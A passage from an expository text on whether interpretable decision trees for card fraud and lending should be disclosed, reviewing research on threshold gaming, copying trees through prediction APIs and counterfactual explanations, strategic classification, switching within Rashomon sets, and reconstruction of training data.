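The ensembles in the payment and network experiments were too large for an attacker to read, but an attacker who gets a copy of a small tree can see what to change without any software. This seems like a reason to keep such a tree secret or to use a model that nobody can read.

### The argument from gaming

The invented fraud tree from the first section flags a payment above €400 if the card is abroad, and a smaller one if it comes within five minutes of the previous payment. The case against using it rests on four claims:

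1. If bank staff can read the tree, thieves will eventually read it too.
2. A thief who reads it can see how to get a payment through, for example by spending €399 instead of €900.
3. The change costs the thief little, and the payment is still fraudulent.
4. Without the tree, the thief would have struggled to find the change.

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, propose measuring the damage by dividing the designer's cost when users know the algorithm by the cost when they don't. If a bank would lose €150,000 a month to thieves who know its tree and €100,000 to thieves who don't, the price of transparency is 1.5.

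When the thief takes €399 instead of €900, the bank loses €501 less, so the threshold limits the damage even if every thief knows it, at least until thieves start making several payments.

Thieves can also find the threshold without seeing the tree. Suppose a thief searches between €0 and €2,000 by making well-spaced payments abroad, halving the range each time. The first four payments are €1,000, €500, €250 and €375, and eight payments locate the threshold to within €8. The bank declines four of the eight, so the thief may lose four cards, but can use the result with every other stolen card. The attackers in the bank-transfer study described earlier didn't need to see the real detector either.

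A bank can show a decision tree to its investigators and auditors without publishing it, so a readable tree does not necessarily end up in the hands of thieves. A small tree leaks more easily than an ensemble, though, because an employee can memorise a tree with three questions and repeat them over the phone. To exploit a stolen ensemble, a thief needs the file and a program to search it for attacks.

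How much a leak matters depends on the tree. Adversarial accuracy is measured against an attacker who knows every threshold, so publishing a robust tree can't lower it. A bank with a realistic threat model therefore gets that level of protection without secrecy, but if it has overlooked something thieves can change, a published tree helps them find it.

### Copying a tree through queries

Some companies sell a model's predictions but keep the model hidden. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that customers of such a service could copy a decision tree. The service they studied, BigML, returned a label and a confidence score for each query, and the two together often identified the leaf that the query reached.

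Suppose a service sells predictions from the fraud tree, and each leaf has a different score. An attacker submits a €900 payment made abroad, thirty minutes after the previous one. By trying other amounts and halving the search range each time, the attacker finds that the score changes at €400. Switching the country also changes the score, but changing the time does not. The leaf therefore covers foreign payments above €400. The attacker repeats this from each payment that gave a new score until no new leaves appear.

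BigML also accepted queries with missing features and returned the result from the point where the tree could go no further. Attackers could use this to copy the tree from the top down, usually with fewer queries. The table shows how often the copies agreed with the originals on test data.

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct answers | Complete queries | Agreement | With incomplete queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
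| German credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100% | 1,150 | 100% |
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.5% | 4,013 | 100% |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.2% | 21,808 | 99.7% |
| Tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% | 29,609 | 100% |

A tree small enough to read also costs little to copy. Tramèr and colleagues set up the German credit tree on BigML and copied it exactly from a second account in under eleven minutes. At the service's lowest fees, the 1,150 queries would have cost less than $6. The tree with 318 leaves took about 26 times as many queries.

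The attack depends on detailed answers from the model. *TrEEStealer* (2026) notes that few researchers have studied copying decision trees since that attack, and that a later method with weaker assumptions needs even more queries. A thief can't make 1,150 test payments with stolen cards, so the danger is greater for models that anyone can query, such as an online loan checker.

### An explanation can be an attack

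A refused customer may ask what would have changed the decision. The answer is called a counterfactual explanation. For a model $f$ and an input $x$, it is the closest input $x'$ that gets a different prediction:

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ne f(x) .$$

Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, define an attacker's change $r$ as the solution to

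$$\min_{r}\ Q(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) \ne f(x),\ \ r \in \mathcal{C} ,$$

where $Q$ measures the change and $\mathcal{C}$ contains the changes that are allowed. If $x'$ is $x + r$, $Q$ is the distance $d$ and every change is allowed, the two problems are identical. For the €410 payment abroad, both have the solution €400. "We would have approved this payment if the amount had been €400 or less" is an explanation for an honest cardholder and an instruction for a thief.

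Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard them as formally equivalent and argue that the difference lies in what the features mean to people. People can make sense of a change in income as an explanation, but not a change in scattered pixels. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent.

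Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that adversarial examples differ from counterfactuals in that they must be misclassified. A model that was always right would still have counterfactuals, since some other input would get a different label, but it would have no adversarial examples. In his example, a loan applicant learns from a counterfactual that the bank would have approved her loan if she had earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer loan. If she instead gets approval by claiming two more pets than she has, she has found an adversarial example.

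Freiesleben also sees a smaller difference between attacks and counterfactuals, in how close each must be to the original input. An attack only has to be close enough to work, but a counterfactual should be the closest input that changes the decision. Otherwise it may include an irrelevant change, such as a different gender, and the applicant could wrongly conclude that gender affected the decision.

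In fraud detection, the tree is right to pass the €410 payment once it is lowered to €400 if an honest customer made the change, but wrong if a thief did. The bank doesn't know which of them it is advising. It could mention only changes that are hard to fake, such as using the card in its usual country, but that advice is useless to an honest customer on holiday.

### Copying a tree through its explanations

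Counterfactuals also make copying easier, because each one reveals the exact position of a threshold. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use this to copy trees and forests exactly. Their algorithm queries the centre of a region to find the nearest counterfactual inside that region. It splits the region at the value that changed, then repeats this on both parts. If a region contains no counterfactual, every input in it gets the same label.

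On the fraud tree, the algorithm could start with a €1,000 payment abroad, made thirty minutes after the previous one. The nearest counterfactual is the same payment at €400, which reveals the first split. A query among the larger payments reveals the split on country, and one among the smaller payments reveals the five-minute limit. Four more queries confirm that nothing else changes the label, so seven queries are enough to recover the whole tree.

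For a tree with $s_j$ thresholds on feature $j$, the formulas of Khouna and colleagues give a worst case of

$$2\prod_j (s_j + 1) - 1$$

queries. That is 15 for one threshold on each of three features, but 6,249 for four thresholds on each of five features. In their tests, the attack needed far fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' method, often by orders of magnitude. It also copied random forests, for which the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest.

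The attack assumes that the service finds the closest counterfactual in any region the attacker chooses, as often as the attacker likes. A lender that explains one refusal at a time reveals much less. Less exact explanations would interfere with this attack but may help others. Two earlier attacks, which trained an imitation model on counterfactuals, worked better with approximate counterfactuals, which were more varied.

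### From reasons to attacks

A bank could give reasons without mentioning any changes. However, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, proved that a complete list of reasons is enough to work out every attack. They define an explanation as a smallest set of feature values that guarantees a prediction, whatever the other features are. A counterexample is a smallest set that guarantees a different prediction. The fraud tree has three of each:

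| Guarantees "fraud" | Guarantees "legitimate" |
|---|---|
| large, abroad | large, at home |
| small, rapid | small, spaced |
| abroad, rapid | at home, spaced |

No path in the tree shows the pair "abroad, rapid" on its own, but the tree flags every such payment regardless of its amount.

Every explanation contradicts every counterexample in at least one feature. Otherwise a payment could match both, and the tree would have to label it both fraudulent and legitimate. Someone who has only the explanations in the left column can therefore reconstruct the counterexamples in the right column by finding the smallest consistent sets of feature values that contradict all three explanations. To change the tree's label for the €900 payment abroad, the thief picks "small, spaced", the counterexample that needs the least change, and leaves everything else as it was.

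The reason given for a single decision reveals less than the whole tree. From "large and abroad", a thief can infer that a smaller or domestic payment might pass, but not that a smaller one will still be flagged if it comes too soon after the last payment.

The proof covers any model that gives each input one prediction, including a neural network. Ignatiev and colleagues tested a network that distinguishes 5s from 6s, using black-and-white images in which only a patch of 20 pixels could vary. For one image of a 5, any single pixel in the patch could guarantee the prediction if it was the right colour. The only counterexample therefore set each of the 20 pixels to the opposite colour. Finding such sets for a network requires solving NP-hard problems, and the number of sets may be exponential. A small tree saves the attacker most of this work, but the attacks exist whether or not anyone can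 read the model.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) reports that results of this kind have since become central to computing exact explanations for trees, ensembles and networks. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives a version for individual decisions, in which a feature belongs to some minimal reason for a decision exactly when it belongs to some minimal change that could reverse it. A bank therefore can't find a minimal reason made up of features useless for evasion, unless thieves can't change those features.

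### When disclosure helps

Some people who change their behaviour to satisfy a model become better candidates. An applicant who repays a debt, for example, may become a safer borrower. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) describes gaming as a change in the features that leaves the true label the same, as when an applicant hides a debt. A thief who spends €399 to stay under a model's threshold is also gaming it, because the transaction is still fraudulent. The chance of real improvement is therefore an argument for disclosing lending models, but not card fraud models.

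It can be hard to tell in advance which changes are real improvements and which are gaming. Earlier models often relied on experts to list the features that people can improve. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) allows for both gaming and improvement without such a list. In its model, which changes count as gaming depends on the rule in use.

Secrecy can also hurt honest applicants. Suppose people who earn at least €30,000 repay their loans, and anyone can overstate their income by up to €2,000. A lender that expects this sets its threshold at €32,000. If the threshold is public, everyone who earns at least €30,000 can reach it and nobody who earns less can. If it is secret, the lender refuses an applicant who truthfully reports €31,000. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) use the term "price of opacity" for the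 extra error that comes from hiding a rule, and give a condition under which it is above zero. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) finds that secrecy also weakens the guaranteed limit on how many mistakes a lender makes when applicants respond to its past rules.

As a side effect of the published threshold, reliable borrowers who earn between €30,000 and €32,000 now have to exaggerate their income. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds the same pattern in its model, where higher thresholds reduce gaming by unqualified applicants but increase it among qualified ones. Higher thresholds also give everyone more reason to improve, if real improvement is feasible.

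These results depend on people responding predictably to the rule. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) contrasts such people with adversaries, against whom a decision-maker benefits from hiding its random choices. Honest cardholders don't adjust their payments to a bank's fraud model, so a bank that publishes its fraud tree gains little from predictable responses.

### Switching to another tree

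A bank whose tree is under attack could replace it with another of similar accuracy. Hsu and colleagues propose keeping a Rashomon set, which contains all the trees nearly as accurate as the best one, and switching to another tree in the set when monitoring or an audit reveals a problem. The bank doesn't have to retrain or know how the attack works.

Whether this helps depends on how the replacement classifies the changed inputs. Let $\hat f$ be the attacked tree, $f$ the replacement, and $x'_i$ a changed input whose true label is $y_i$. If the old tree is wrong about $x'_i$, the new tree either is wrong too or disagrees with the old one:

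$$\mathbf{1}[\hat f(x'_i) \ne y_i] \ \le\ \mathbf{1}[f(x'_i) \ne y_i] + \mathbf{1}[f(x'_i) \ne \hat f(x'_i)] .$$

Let $L'$ be a tree's error rate on the changed inputs, and $H'$ the share of those inputs on which the two trees disagree. Averaging over all the inputs and rearranging gives

$$L'(f) \ \ge\ L'(\hat f) - H'(f, \hat f) .$$

If an attack fools the old tree on 80 of 100 payments and the new tree classifies 30 of the 100 differently, the new tree still gets at least 50 wrong. It gets more than 50 wrong if the old tree classified any of those 30 correctly.

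The country-first tree described earlier, which checks the amount of foreign payments and the timing of domestic ones, also classifies all twenty invented payments correctly. Suppose thieves discover that the original tree passes every large domestic payment, and start making domestic payments of €900 two minutes apart. Switching to the country-first tree would stop these payments, but not foreign payments of €399, which both trees pass.

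Hsu and colleagues tested the idea on six data sets, with Rashomon sets that averaged between 100,000 and 1.5 million trees. They attacked the best tree in each set and measured how well the others classified the changed inputs. Trees that disagreed more with the best tree on unchanged cases usually did better. The rank correlation was above 0.7 on four data sets but lower on the Adult income data and the bank marketing data. On those two, some trees that matched the best tree on every unchanged case still resisted the attack. The inequality allows this because it concerns only disagreement on changed inputs.

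Switching models gave only partial protection in an experiment with ten image classifiers. The classifiers averaged 97% accuracy without an attack. An attack on one of them reduced its accuracy to 44%, while the other nine averaged 62% on the same images. Switching therefore recovered about a third of the lost accuracy.

### Attacks on several trees at once

An attacker who knows several of the trees can look for a change that fools all of them. Hsu and colleagues tested this with up to ten very different trees per data set, searching every combination of their regions. As the attack targeted more trees, it became weaker against each one. It did less damage to the best tree than an attack on that tree alone, but more across the whole group.

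Having several trees protects a bank that chooses among them unpredictably. If the bank uses one tree at a time, a thief has to fool only that tree and can start again after each switch. Switching therefore delays thieves only until they learn the new tree, which they can simply read if the bank publishes it. Switching also affects honest customers, who may follow the bank's advice and then face a different rule.

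A majority vote among trees can resist an attack without detecting it, but only if the trees fail on different inputs. Suppose an attack fools each of 101 trees 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, Hsu and colleagues' upper bound on the chance that it fools the majority is about 0.015%. If the correlation between any two trees is 0.2, the bound rises to 52%, so the vote is no longer guaranteed to do better than a single tree. A model of 101 trees is also too large for people to read.

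### What the extra trees reveal

Each additional tree a bank discloses can reveal more about its training data. Suppose the bank publishes the original fraud tree with the number of honest and fraudulent training payments in each leaf. For every payment, the tree leaves out one of three facts: size, country or timing. It doesn't show, for example, how many of the ten small, spaced payments came from abroad.

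If the bank also publishes the country-first tree with its counts, a reader can combine the two trees to work out all three facts for 14 of the 20 payments. For the other six, which are large foreign payments, only the timing remains unknown. The second tree gives the reader new information because it groups the payments differently, which is also why it can resist some attacks on the first.

Hsu and colleagues measured this leak with DRAFT, a program that reconstructs the training data of random forests. They trained Rashomon sets on samples of 100 records and gave DRAFT up to 200 trees from each set. It reconstructed the data more accurately from trees that differed strongly from the best one than from trees similar to it. Trees chosen at even intervals, from the most similar to the least, revealed even more. A single tree with few leaves revealed less than a larger tree, but a large collection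 of small trees revealed more than a collection of larger ones.

They also suggest that the bank stop disclosing trees once the reconstruction error has fallen 35% below a baseline, or earlier if extra trees no longer add much robustness.

| Data set | Privacy limit | Robustness levels off | Trees to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal records) | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| FICO (home-equity loans) | 6 | 4 | 4 |
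| Diabetes | 120 | 12 | 12 |

The 35% limit is only an illustration, and the samples were small, so these numbers are a poor guide for a bank with millions of records. Reconstructing the general pattern of the data also does not prove that a particular person is in it. Hsu and colleagues showed that changing a few records barely alters the Rashomon set of a large data set, which makes a person's presence harder to prove.

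A bank can limit the leak by keeping its reserve trees private and disclosing only the one in use. But if attackers can copy that tree through queries, each switch to a reserve tree gives them another one to compare with those they already have.
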